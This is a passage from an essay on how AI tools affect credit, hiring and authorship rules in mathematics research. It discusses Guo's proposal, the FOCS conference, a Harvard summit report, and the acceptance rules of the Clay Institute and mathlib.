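In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes giving authors credit only for contributions that standard AI tools could not reproduce. These might include choosing the problem, creating a concept or making the decisive observation. Any part of a paper that the tools could reproduce would not count, even if a person did it by hand.

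Guo's rule would reward people for doing what is still hard for AI, but the reward shrinks as AI improves. Suppose an author finishes a paper with ten ideas in January, when AI can reproduce six of them. If AI can reproduce nine by December, when a hiring committee meets, the paper's credit will have fallen by three-quarters, from four ideas to one. If Borretti is right about taste, AI will reproduce the tenth idea too, and the rule would accurately measure the disappearance of the human role without preventing it.

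Theoretical computer scientists haven't settled on an approach to AI for the FOCS conference, the subject of Servedio, Canetti and Rabani's survey. AI doesn't make speaking time at a conference any less scarce. If FOCS gave that time only to people who could explain a result and answer questions about it, authors would have to understand their theorems whether or not AI had found them.

### Rules that would keep people in the work

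A requirement like that would preserve a human role, but a limit on the number of papers or on who can be listed as an author would still let AI do the mathematician's job. Most rules in force are limits of this second kind, and no government has adopted the ban on superintelligence that Borretti wants.

Some mathematicians have proposed going further. In October, 32 people from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to discuss the future of research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes nonbinding recommendations that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries, and that partnerships with industry ensure "humans shape the future direction of mathematics". These are the jobs described in the selection and direction objections. The participants also urge departments to start changing how they hire and review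 people now, though they acknowledge that this may mean more work for staff.

The two rules that come closest to protecting a human role in research are older than this debate. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires broad acceptance by mathematicians, and mathlib requires a maintainer's approval. Neither rule depends on people being better than AI at the job. But the Riemann hypothesis was settled before any decision by the Clay Institute, and Alpöge's 17 million lines never had to go into mathlib.
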